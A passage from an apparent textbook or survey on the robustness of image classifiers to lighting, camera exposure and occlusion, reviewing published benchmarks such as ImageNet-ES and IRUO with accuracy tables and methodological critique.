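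According to New York University's release notes, the usual split of these images uses five toys of each category for training and the other five for testing. All six lightings appear in both halves, so the split does not test classifiers under new lighting. On a small version of the set, *Deep Learning* (LeCun, 2008) reports an error of 6.0% for a CNN and 11.6% for an SVM, both trained on toys under every lighting in the test.

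Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, made the test harder by training small CNNs on one lighting and testing them on all six. They compared a plain CNN with two versions that contain fixed filters modelled on cells in the retina. Such a filter has positive weights in the centre that add up to 1 and negative weights around them that add up to −1. On an evenly lit patch with a value of 100, it gives 100 − 100 = 0, so it responds to local contrast and ignores overall brightness. One version has a single filter of this kind, and the other adds a second filter with the signs reversed, which responds to dark spots on a light background. Accuracy in percent was:

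| | Training light | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4 | Light 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 88.4 | 82.2 | 46.4 | 86.2 | 58.8 | 79.5 |
| One fixed filter | 91.0 | 90.6 | 62.5 | 87.3 | 61.8 | 81.6 |
| Two fixed filters | 93.3 | 90.9 | 56.7 | 91.2 | 61.9 | 88.2 |

The plain CNN lost 2 points under light 3 and 42 points under light 2, so its average accuracy under the new lightings (71%) is a poor guide to its accuracy under any one of them. The fixed filters helped, but the two-filter network already had much of its advantage under the training light. Its accuracy fell by an average of 15.5 points under the new lightings, compared with 17.8 for the plain CNN. The scores are not enough to determine whether lights 2 and 4 are difficult because of their direction or their strength.

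A network that coped with a new lamp could still do poorly on noisy images. When Babaiee and colleagues added strong artificial noise to images taken under the training light, the two-filter network was still 70.4% accurate. Accuracy fell to 35.2% for the one-filter network and to 26.5% for the plain CNN, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

Another experiment tested reversed edges, which moving a lamp can produce, by swapping light and dark throughout an image. A plain CNN trained on ordinary handwritten digits scored 99.1% on new digits but 29.0% on inverted ones. With both fixed filters, it scored 93.9% on the inverted digits. So a learned classifier can be as sensitive to the sign of an edge as SIFT is, unless its design or training data prevents that.

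### Multiplying the pixel values

Digital tests change intensity alone. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, took 50 photographs from each ImageNet class and multiplied all the colour values by 24 factors from 0.5 to 2.9, clipping the results at 255. Accuracy in percent for three of their six CNNs was:

| Factor | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
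|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 85.8 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| 1.5 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 63.5 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 66.5 | 48.6 |
| 2.9 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 28.5 |

Doubling the pixel values lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 14 points, while halving them lowered it by only 6. Clipping probably explains much of the difference. Doubling turns every value of 128 or more into 255, and multiplying by 2.9 does the same to every value of 88 or more, whereas halving only merges neighbouring values. At the strongest setting, ResNet-50's lead over GoogLeNet shrinks from 10 points to 1.

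The accuracies on unchanged photographs are surprisingly high, since AlexNet normally scores about 56% on ImageNet test photographs and ResNet-50 about 76%. Some of the photographs may therefore come from the training set. If so, the table may not show how accurately the networks classify new ones.

The script multiplies every pixel by the same factor, so it adds no shadows to the images, despite the paper's title. The images also lack the noise of a real dark scene. If a tester takes a photograph with 10,000 photons per pixel and divides its values by 100, the noise stays at 1% of the signal, whereas a camera that collected only 100 photons per pixel would record 10% noise. Digital brightening is similarly unrealistic, since it clips the highlights but adds none of the noise or motion blur that a camera introduces when it brightens a dark scene. Because the camera compensates for low light,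 a night photograph can even have the same average brightness as a daytime one, and a test based on brightness would then register no change.

### ImageNet-ES: photographing a screen in a dark room

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) rephotographed existing images with a real camera to include the camera's effects on the image. They built a completely dark room with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and a camera under computer control. The screen showed 2,000 photographs, ten from each of 200 ImageNet classes. The camera photographed each one many times with the lamps on and with the lamps off, and a program cropped the captures to the picture on the screen. Three people checked that the captures lined up with the originals.

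Half of the photographs formed a validation set and half a test set. For each test photograph and each state of the lamps, the camera took five shots with automatic exposure and one at each of 27 manual settings:

- ISO 250, 2,000 or 16,000
- shutter open for 1/4, 1/60 or 1/1,000 of a second
- lens opening f/5, f/9 or f/16, where a higher number means a smaller opening

The validation set used 64 manual settings, with four values for each control. The full collection, called ImageNet-ES for "environment" and "sensor", contains 202,000 captures including the automatic shots, with 138,000 for validation and 64,000 for testing.

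OpenCLIP is a CLIP-type model trained on 2 billion captioned images, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images. Accuracy on the test photographs, in percent, was as follows.

| Network | Original photographs | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small CNN) | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
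| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP, largest | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2, largest | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The best camera setting serves as a control. With it, the largest DINOv2 comes within half a point of its accuracy on the original images, so photographing a screen does little harm by itself. ResNet-50 remains 6 points below its accuracy on the originals. Baek and colleagues chose the best setting by its accuracy on the test photographs, so these figures show what a good setting can achieve, but a camera without access to the labels might not find it.

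The average over 27 settings is harder to interpret. The amount of light and gain differs by a factor of about 160,000 between the darkest and brightest combinations, and some captures have lost essential detail.

Automatic exposure is closer to ordinary use. All the networks received the same automatically exposed captures, and the largest DINOv2 labelled 84.3% of them correctly, so most of the captures must have contained enough information to identify the object. In most of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong, clipping and noise had therefore left enough information, but ResNet-50 failed to use it.

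Surprisingly, ResNet-50 did worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting. Baek and colleagues point out that automatic exposure is designed to please people and may not suit a network. In their examples, some images from the best settings were so light that people would struggle to recognise the object, while some from the worst settings were easier for people. The dark room may also have contributed, because a camera tends to overexpose a bright screen when much of the frame around it is black.

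Camera settings affected accuracy much more than the lamps did. Under automatic exposure, ResNet-50 scored 34.4% with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off. With the lamps on, its accuracy ranged from 79.0% on the five best camera settings to 4.5% on the five worst. At a fixed manual setting, switching the lamps on or off changed a network's accuracy by up to 18.2 points, so the right setting depends on the lighting.

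### Digital augmentation did not carry over to real captures

Developers often try to make classifiers robust by altering their training images. Baek and colleagues tested whether this helps with real exposures by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on six combinations of images. The mild alterations changed colours and reduced the number of brightness levels. The heavy ones came from AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, and DeepAugment, which distorts images with another neural network. Some of the runs replaced half of the training images with real captures from the validation set, leaving out those that were too distorted. Accuracy in percent was:

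| Fine-tuning images | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, resizing and flips only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With mild alterations | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| With mild and heavy alterations | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| With real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| With real captures and mild alterations | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| With real captures and all alterations | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

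Adding the heavy alterations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on the real captures from 50.4% to 49.1%. The 1.3-point drop is too small to conclude that heavy augmentation does harm, particularly as all the test captures show the same 1,000 photographs. But a developer who saw only the ImageNet-C results would have wrongly expected some improvement on the real captures.

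Another result from the same paper seems to suggest the opposite. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 53.3% under automatic exposure, compared with 32.2% for the standard ResNet-50. However, the augmented network was also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so the extra data may explain the difference.

Training on real captures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by about 4 to 6 points. It barely lowered accuracy on ordinary images, except when the heavy alterations were also present. The training and test captures came from the same camera, screen and room, although the photographs and manual settings differed. Part of the gain may therefore disappear with a different camera.

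### Printed photographs under six lightings

Because a screen produces its own light, turning on a lamp in front of it only adds a faint haze over the displayed photograph. The lamp does not light the objects in the photograph, so their shadows stay the same. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest real objects or printed photographs as more realistic replacements.

In the follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the 1,000 test photographs on A4 sheets of reflection-resistant plastic, fixed each one to a board 28 cm from the camera and lit it with two lamps in six combinations of strength and direction. They left out complete darkness because the prints would have looked black. Using the same camera settings as before, they took 192,000 captures, which make up the dataset ImageNet-ES Diverse.

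Under automatic exposure, ResNet-50 scored 17.6% on the printed images, compared with 32.2% on the screen, and the largest DINOv2 scored 62.8%, compared with 84.3%. Automatic exposure now gave better results than the average manual setting for every network tested, which is consistent with the suspicion that the bright screen had thrown off the camera's automatic exposure. Printing may account for part of the extra loss, although the team compared several papers and print resolutions to limit its effect.

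*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee et al., 2026) reports separate results for each lighting. A CLIP ViT scored 87.6% on the originals, 49.0% on the screen captures and 37.7% on the prints, again with automatic exposure. Its accuracy on the prints ranged from 34.9% to 39.4% across the six lightings, so rearranging the lamps changed it by less than 5 points, compared with the drop of about 50 points from the originals to the photographed prints.

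The direction of light matters more for solid objects than for a flat print, which has no faces that turn towards or away from a lamp and no parts that cast shadows on the rest. Lamps can only make the print brighter or create a gradual change in brightness across it, and the camera's exposure cancels much of that. On the solid toys in NORB, a new lighting condition lowered accuracy by up to 42 points. The small CNNs tested had seen only one lighting condition in training, so the figure probably overstates the drop for a network trained on millions of varied photographs. Measuring the drop for a current network would require photographing solid objects under a moving lamp with fixed camera settings. The CLIP model in the 2026 test dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, so newer vision encoders may cope better with poor exposure.

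### Why coloured light did so little harm

In the rendered test by Ibrahim and colleagues, changing the colour of the light lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. This is consistent with the large drops on real captures, because the two tests changed different things.

Coloured light multiplies each channel by its own factor. Suppose the sign's red paint is (180, 30, 40) in red, green and blue, and its white letters are (230, 230, 230). A warm lamp with factors of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 changes these to (180, 24, 20) and (230, 184, 115). The letters now look yellowish, but they still differ from the paint by 160 levels in the green channel, and their outlines have not moved. Ordinary training also includes recoloured images, and the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested lost little accuracy even on greyscale versions of everyday photographs.

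Exposure in a real camera can erase edges and add noise, and a renderer omits these effects unless the tester includes them. Strongly coloured light can cause the same problems. Under a lamp that emits almost no blue light, the blue channel records little except noise, and high gain may clip the red channel.

### Letting the network choose the exposure

If a good camera setting can restore most of the lost accuracy, a system could look for that setting before it classifies anything. The 2025 paper proposes a method called Lens that does this without labels. The camera photographs the scene at several settings p, and the network computes class probabilities for each photograph. Lens keeps the photograph in which the most likely class has the highest probability:

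chosen setting = the p for which max_c P(c | photograph at p) is highest

The paper compares Lens with two ideal choices that require the correct labels. One is the single fixed setting with the best average over all the networks and both sets of captures. The other picks the best setting for each photograph and each network. Accuracy on the prints, in percent, was:

| Network | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best setting per photograph |
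|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.6 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 63.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 21.8 | 45.9 | 42.2 | 66.9 |
| OpenCLIP, largest | 45.5 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 87.9 |
| DINOv2, largest | 62.8 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 92.8 |

Lens improves every network a great deal. On the prints, however, one well-chosen fixed setting does just as well for the two largest networks, so most of their gain there comes from avoiding automatic exposure. On the screen captures, Lens averages 85.6% over 12 networks, against 73.4% for the fixed setting, which has to serve for both bright screens and dull prints even though they need different exposures. A fixed setting would do worse still outdoors, where the light varies far more than in this room.

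The full search takes 27 photographs and 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres. Restricting the search to the 18 quickest settings cuts this to 0.16 seconds, or about 2 metres of travel. With this restriction, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, barely changes on the screen, from 73.8% to 73.7%. On the prints it falls from 34.6% to 25.1%, because they don't emit light and a short exposure collects too little from them.

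Lens also fails when a network makes a confident but wrong prediction for a badly exposed photograph, which helps explain why it falls short of the best setting for each photograph. Im and colleagues try to avoid this by comparing the network's early measurements with those it produces for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their method keeps the five closest captures, makes 64 cropped or flipped versions of each, and takes a majority vote among the 3% of versions with the most certain predictions. With a tuned version of the CLIP ViT, it reached 87.9% on the screen captures and 67.3% on the prints.

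Much of that improvement comes from using several photographs. When Im and colleagues chose captures by confidence, as Lens does, but combined the predictions from five captures by vote instead of using one, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.0% on the screen and from 65.1% to 66.8% on the prints. Their own selection rule added another 0.9 points on the screen and 0.5 on the prints. They also imitated different exposures digitally by varying the brightness and colour of a single automatic shot. They tested this with seven existing methods that adapt a classifier at test time. It lowered accuracy on the screen captures for all seven and changed accuracy on the prints by less than a point. Taking several photographs requires a still scene, so the approach suits an inspection camera better than a camera on a moving car.

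## Occlusion

Occlusion occurs when something in front of an object hides part of it from the camera. For example, a branch across the lower half of a stop sign replaces that half with leaves in the image, whereas the whole sign is still in view at night or from far away.

### How much, which parts and what kind of cover

Testers usually state the severity of occlusion as the fraction hidden, of either the object or the whole image. If a sign fills a quarter of the image and a branch hides half of the sign and nothing else, the occlusion is 50% of the object but 12.5% of the image. Many tests group images into bands by severity. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026), which deals with an object's orientation rather than its label, uses bands of 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80% of the object. Its proposed method did better than the methods it was compared with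 in the lowest band but worse in the highest, so a ranking from one band may not hold in another.

Which parts are hidden also matters. A branch over the word "STOP" hides more evidence than a branch of the same size over plain red paint.

Finally, the cover can be contiguous, like a parked van, or diffuse, like a wire fence. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, define diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that do not belong to the occluder. Take a chequerboard that hides half of the image in squares k pixels wide, and count only the four neighbours that share a side with a pixel. Each square has k² pixels and so 4k² neighbours, of which 4k lie outside the square:

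diffuseness = 4k / 4k² = 1/k

A chequerboard of single pixels has a diffuseness of 1, and one with 16-pixel squares has a diffuseness of 1/16, although both hide half of the image.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

An occluder removes evidence for the correct label, and its own surface may add evidence for a wrong one. A classifier that adds up local features, as BagNet does, can cope well with the missing evidence and still mislabel the image because of features on the occluder.

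Suppose that each visible patch of the object favours the correct label over some rival by m points on average, and that each patch of the occluder favours the rival by d points. If the occluder covers a fraction h of the patches, then:

lead of the correct label = (1 − h) · m − h · d

A blank cover, such as a grey board, favours neither label, so d = 0. The original label's lead shrinks as the hidden fraction h grows, but it stays positive while any of the sign is visible, so the label does not change. If the lead on the uncovered sign is m = 2 and a branch favours the other label by d = 3, the lead reaches zero at h = m / (m + d) = 0.4. A branch that covers half of the sign would therefore change the label.

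The formula assumes that every patch shows either the object or the occluder, which is roughly true when the occluder is a van but not when it is a fence. For a feature that depends on a window of 33 × 33 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, a board over the left half of the image leaves about 42% of the possible windows completely clear. If randomly chosen squares of 16 × 16 pixels cover the same area instead, hardly any local feature stays intact, because every window overlaps nine squares of the grid and the chance that all nine are uncovered is less than 0.2%.

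### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

The best-known occlusion test for transformers blacks out parts of an image instead of covering them with realistic objects. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each ImageNet validation image into a 14 × 14 grid of 16 × 16-pixel squares and blacked out squares at random. With half of the squares black, ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, reached 70%. The larger DeiT-B still reached 37% with 90% of the squares black.

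ResNet-50's steep drop in accuracy fits the calculation about 33-pixel windows, since black squares put false edges into nearly every region its filters cover. Its features just before the classification layer had a correlation of only 0.13 with those for the intact photographs, compared with 0.77 for DeiT-B.

However, this is an easy form of occlusion for a transformer. The black squares coincide with the network's patches, so each patch is either intact or completely blank. The blank patches all look alike and resemble no object, and Naseer and colleagues found that the deeper layers attend mainly to the remaining patches. Because the squares are chosen at random, some of each part of the object also tends to stay visible. When half of the squares are black, a part that covers 2 × 2 squares is completely hidden only about one time in 16.

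Naseer and colleagues varied the size and position of the black squares to see how much their alignment with the transformers' patches mattered. The transformers did best when the squares' size was a multiple of the patch size. Their advantage over CNNs shrank considerably when the squares were 56 pixels wide, which can hide everything useful at once. When the researchers shifted the squares out of alignment with the patches, the general pattern held, but one large transformer, ViT-L, became much less accurate. The models generally did worse when half of the individual pixels were blacked out than when half of the squares were.

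The comparison also mixes the effects of architecture and training, because the DeiT networks were trained on heavily altered images and ResNet-50 was not. Naseer and colleagues partly addressed this by training both kinds of network on Stylized-ImageNet without further alterations. The transformers were again more robust to missing squares, so the architecture seems to help with this type of occlusion.

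### Vehicles behind pasted objects

Real occluders have texture and edges, and are often recognisable objects themselves. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) used 500 photographs of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, each with two to four cut-out objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted over the vehicle. In 77% of the images, the cut-outs hid 60 to 80% of the vehicle. The networks they tested had trained only on vehicles in full view.

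| | Nothing hidden | Vehicle mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| Part-voting model | 92.9% | 67.0% |
| Part-voting model without positions | 89.9% | 58.9% |

Zhu and colleagues excluded from the human score 5,359 of the 24,700 answers they considered, because these fitted none of the five categories or more than one. If all of them counted as wrong, people would score about 73%, still higher than any of the models. People had unlimited time, but their task was harder in that they typed the name of whatever they saw without knowing the categories, while the models chose among five labels and would have scored about 20% by guessing. The images evidently contained enough information to identify most of the vehicles.

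Zhu and colleagues designed the part-voting model, which finds parts such as wheels and licence plates from smaller features around them, then uses the parts' positions to classify the vehicle. When the researchers kept only the strongest score for each part and discarded its position, accuracy fell by 3 points on unoccluded vehicles and by 8 on occluded ones. The positions of the parts therefore seem to matter more when some parts are hidden. The model's lead over the CNNs is harder to interpret because it had also learned from labelled examples of 113 types of parts.

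Another experiment suggests that a method that helps with blank masks may not help when real objects cause the occlusion. Zhu and colleagues added a memory to AlexNet that stores its responses to intact objects and is meant to complete its partial responses to occluded ones. The memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on objects behind blank masks, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% on the vehicles behind pasted objects. They suggest that a blank mask mostly silences parts of the network, whereas a real object also activates parts that respond to the wrong things. However, the two tests used different pictures, and the memory may have been too small for the more varied vehicle photographs.

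### IRUO: real occluders and 20 human observers

Pasted objects can look out of place, and five kinds of vehicle are a narrow test, so Kassaw and colleagues built Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) from videos in which objects hide one another naturally. It has about 88,000 images in 23 mostly animal classes, at three levels of occlusion: none, up to half of the object hidden, and more than half hidden. Images from the same video never appear in both the training and the test set for a class. Kassaw and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on only the unoccluded IRUO images.

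To compare classifiers with people, Kassaw and colleagues filtered out small and blurry test images, then drew eight per class at each occlusion level, 552 in all. Twenty observers labelled 200 images each, so about seven people saw each image. The observers answered a series of questions that led from broad groups such as "animal" to one of the 23 classes, so they didn't have to remember the whole list. Kassaw and colleagues excluded the two observers who did worst relative to others on the same images.

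The table below shows accuracy on these images, with the highest level of occlusion in the last column. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of photographs and their labels, and Swin-B is a vision transformer that combines small patches into larger ones step by step.

| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 0.84 |
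| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 0.82 |
| DeiT-B | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 0.86 |
| ResNeXt-50 (CNN) | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 0.77 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 0.73 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 0.65 |
| ViT-B | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% | 0.91 |

Swin-B with Mixup scores within 3 points of people even when more than half of the object is hidden. Each occlusion level has only 184 images, which gives a score of this size a standard error of about 3 points, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. The network's deficit changed little when Kassaw and colleagues merged similar classes, such as parrots and other birds, which suggests that confusion about fine distinctions did not lower people's scores much.

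Despite its near-human accuracy here, the network may still be worse than people at identifying some half-hidden objects. In crowded videos, the occluder is often another animal of the same kind. A zebra behind another zebra is easy to label correctly, because the label for the one in front is also right for the one behind. IRUO does not mark these cases, so nobody knows how much they raise the scores of people and networks.

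CompositionalNet, a network designed for occlusion, came last at both occluded levels. It groups a CNN's features into clusters that resemble parts and classifies each region as object or occluder. It had outperformed ordinary CNNs in earlier tests on vehicles occluded by pasted objects. On IRUO it starts 8 points below VGG-16, and the gap widens as more of the object is hidden. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that IRUO's scenes and classes are too varied for it. Modelling parts had not helped the older pedestrian detectors under occlusion either.

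### A network that keeps its accuracy because it has little to lose

ViT-B keeps a larger share of its accuracy under occlusion than any other entry in the table, including people. Its accuracy falls from 0.674 on unoccluded objects to 0.614 when more than half of the object is hidden, so it keeps 91%. Swin-B with Mixup falls from 0.940 to 0.772 and keeps 82%. Swin-B is still the better choice of the two because it is more accurate at every level, by 27 points on unoccluded objects, 17 with up to half hidden and 16 with more than half hidden.

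ViT-B's ratio is high mainly because its accuracy on unoccluded images is low. On the full test set of 26,400 images, it scores 80.0% on unoccluded objects and 47.7% at the highest occlusion level, so it retains 60%. Swin-B with Mixup drops from 89.4% to 59.7% and retains 67%, which reverses the order of the two models. ViT-B's unusually low 67.4% on the smaller set is hard to explain by sampling error alone. That set weights every class equally and excludes blurry and small images, and either choice could have affected ViT-B more than the other models.

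On the full set, models that are more accurate on unoccluded objects are generally more accurate on occluded ones too. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of the models has a special advantage under occlusion, and that improving ordinary accuracy is one way to improve accuracy under occlusion.

### Boxes as stand-ins for real occluders

Real occlusion is expensive to collect and label, so Kassaw and colleagues also tested whether artificial occluders give the same results. They covered unoccluded IRUO images with white boxes, black boxes, boxes of random noise, boxes with a zebra print, or cut-out objects. Accuracy with more than half of the object hidden, on the full test set, was:

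| | Real occluders | Black boxes | Zebra-print boxes | Cut-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B with Mixup | 59.7% | 78.9% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| DeiT-B | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 49.6% | 57.4% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| ViT-B | 47.7% | 25.8% | 15.6% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| CompositionalNet | 32.1% | 46.4% | 24.9% | 43.7% |

Kassaw and colleagues ranked 14 versions of the models under each type of occluder. In their Friedman test, the rankings clearly agreed more than random ones would (p < 0.00000001 at both levels). But five of the six rankings came from artificial occluders, so the test could give this result even if the ranking for real occluders were rather different. The table supports the narrower conclusion that Swin-B and DeiT-B usually beat the CNNs by a wide margin under both real and artificial occluders. ViT-B, however, is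 far worse than ResNet-50 behind black boxes and slightly better behind real occluders.

The artificial tests are less useful for predicting accuracy itself. Swin-B is 19 points more accurate on objects covered by black boxes than on objects behind real occluders, while ViT-B is 22 points less accurate. Part of the difference may come from the photographs, because objects heavily hidden in real scenes may also be smaller or blurrier.

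Artificial occluders can also make a training method seem more useful than it is. CutMix replaces a rectangle in a training photograph with a piece of another photograph. It raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy on the zebra-print images from 26.7% to 48.4%, but accuracy on objects behind real occluders fell from 49.6% to 48.0%. Because the training images contained pasted rectangles, the network probably learned to cope with rectangles more than with occlusion in general.

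Comparing the black and zebra-print columns nearly separates the two effects of an occluder, since the boxes have the same distribution of sizes and differ only in their surface. DeiT-B loses 39 points when the boxes change from black to zebra print, ResNeXt-50 loses 31, and Swin-B with Mixup loses only 4. "Zebra" is one of the 23 classes, so the print probably adds direct evidence for a wrong label. A count of how often each network predicted "zebra" would settle this, but Kassaw and colleagues do not report one.

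ViT-B scores 25.8% when black boxes cover part of the image, while DeiT-B, which has essentially the same architecture, scores 74.8%. A transformer's tolerance of blank areas therefore depends heavily on its training, which also limits what one can conclude from patch dropping.

### Fences, rain and snow

Kassaw and colleagues then compared solid grey boxes with grey grids and slanted lines that hid the same share of the object. Five new observers labelled 250 images. When boxes hid most of the object, Swin-B did about as well as people. It did clearly worse with grids and lines, scoring about 9 points lower than with boxes at the highest level of occlusion.

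In a second experiment, the cover consisted of evenly spaced squares from 1 to 16 pixels wide. With 16-pixel squares, Swin-B again came close to human performance, but squares of 4 pixels or less hurt it much more than they hurt people. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that this is because Swin-B cuts the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so small squares leave few patches uncovered, but they did not test networks with different patch sizes. The 250 images in each experiment are also split among many combinations of pattern and severity, so the individual human scores are rough.

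A test of CLIP-type models found a similar weakness. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 types of military vehicle and covered them with grey in several ways. "Slide" hides the image from left to right, "snow" scatters dots 1 to 3 pixels across, and "rain" draws thin streaks. The researchers raised the share of the image covered from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points and summarised the results as:

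NAUC = average accuracy over all levels of cover / accuracy on uncovered images

NAUC, the normalised area under the curve, is a version of retained accuracy, so it can mislead in the same way. Multiplying NAUC by the accuracy on uncovered images gives the average accuracy, which the last column shows for snow.

| | Uncovered accuracy | NAUC, slide | NAUC, snow | Average accuracy under snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
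| CLIP with a CNN | 34.8% | 0.72 | 0.38 | 13% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 34.8% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 21% |
| PE-Core, medium size | 81.0% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 49% |
| CLIPA, no further training | 55.6% | 0.76 | 0.54 | 30% |
| CLIPA, final layer trained | 84.0% | 0.74 | 0.36 | 30% |
| CLIPA, fully fine-tuned | 93.3% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 42% |

Every model in the table has a lower NAUC under snow than under the sliding cover. When 80% of the image was hidden, PE-Core, a CLIP-type model from 2025, lost 60 points of accuracy with rain but only 22 with six vertical bars.

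The two original CLIP models start from the same accuracy, so their NAUC values are comparable. The ViT has a clear advantage under snow and almost none under the sliding cover. This agrees with the calculation about local windows, since snow is thin and scattered and hides part of most small regions, while the sliding cover has a solid edge and leaves whole regions intact for either kind of network.

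Full fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of CLIPA, another CLIP-type model, under snow from 30% to 42%, and the fine-tuned model did at least as well as the original at every level of snow. However, its NAUC fell from 0.54 to 0.45, which suggests lower robustness to snow. With 30% of the image covered by snow, the version with only the final layer trained scored 43.1%, compared with 49.1% for the original.

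Van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation only once, with roughly 30 test images per class, so differences of a few points mean little. They attribute PE-Core's advantage over a CLIPA model of similar size to better training, but the PE-Core version also takes larger images (336 pixels instead of 224). The grey dots and streaks imitate the pattern of snow and rain but not their brightness or blur.

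### Occlusion among ordinary errors

All these tests select or create occluded images. ImageNet-X shows how often occlusion accompanies errors on ordinary test photographs. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of the same class and mark which of 16 factors set it apart. The factors include "object blocking", meaning that another object covers part of the labelled one, and "partial view", meaning that the edge of the photograph cuts it off. For each factor they computed:

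error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

The ratio for a factor is a model's error rate on photographs with that factor divided by its overall error rate, so a ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference. A ViT with 84% accuracy had a ratio of about 2 for object blocking, so it misclassified about 32% of the photographs with blocked objects, compared with 16% overall. Texture and unusual subcategories, such as rare breeds, had similar ratios. Across more than 2,000 models, object blocking was consistently among the factors with the highest ratios.

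The ViT performed well on partial views. A photograph that cuts off half of a car removes evidence without replacing it, so misleading evidence from the occluding object may partly explain why occlusion is harder. Training may also explain the difference, because random cropping often produces partial views. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that stronger cropping made a ResNet-50 more robust to them.

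Some of the errors may also be labeling errors. When one object is in front of another, a photograph may need two labels, but ImageNet allows only one. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's labels were least reliable for the factors on which models performed worst.

Object blocking was the main difference in fewer than 1% of the ImageNet validation photographs. Even at twice the average error rate, these photographs account for less than 2% of all errors, so a classifier could become much better at handling occlusion without a noticeable change in its ImageNet score.

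### Painting over the occluder

If much of the harm comes from the occluder's surface, painting over it should help. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, tested this with DINOv2, which they fine-tuned to distinguish 196 car models. They covered the cars with irregular shapes filled with grey, smoke, rubble or vegetation. Vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy far more than grey did, and smoke, which has little texture, was less harmful than those two. So misleading evidence also lowers the accuracy of a network much newer than those in the 2019 test.

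One method looks for regions that do not resemble anything in a set of unoccluded car photographs and paints them grey. It then estimates how much of the image is hidden and passes the image to one of several networks, each trained with a different maximum amount of grey cover. No single network did best at every level of occlusion. Averaged over those levels, the method scored 23.7 points higher than a network trained only on unoccluded cars and 18.5 points higher than one trained on cars behind vegetation.

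The method depends on finding the occluder. Gijzen and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a hidden pixel receives a higher suspicion score than a visible one; guessing would give 50%. For vegetation, the rate was 96% with a fifth of the image covered, but only 67% with four fifths covered. All the occluders were cut-outs pasted onto a single collection of car photographs, so the gain for cars behind real branches has not yet been measured.

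## Common corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A common corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, degrades an image without regard to the classifier. An adversarial perturbation is a change that a person or program found by searching for ways to make the classifier fail. A leaf on a stop sign can be a corruption if the wind blew it there, or an adversarial perturbation if someone tried it in fifty places and glued it where the classifier failed.

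### How 98% reliability can become 0%

To compare the two cases, a tester fixes a set S of allowed changes, such as all rotations up to 30°. Average-case accuracy is the share of correct labels over all images and all changes in S. Worst-case accuracy, as before, is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every change in S.

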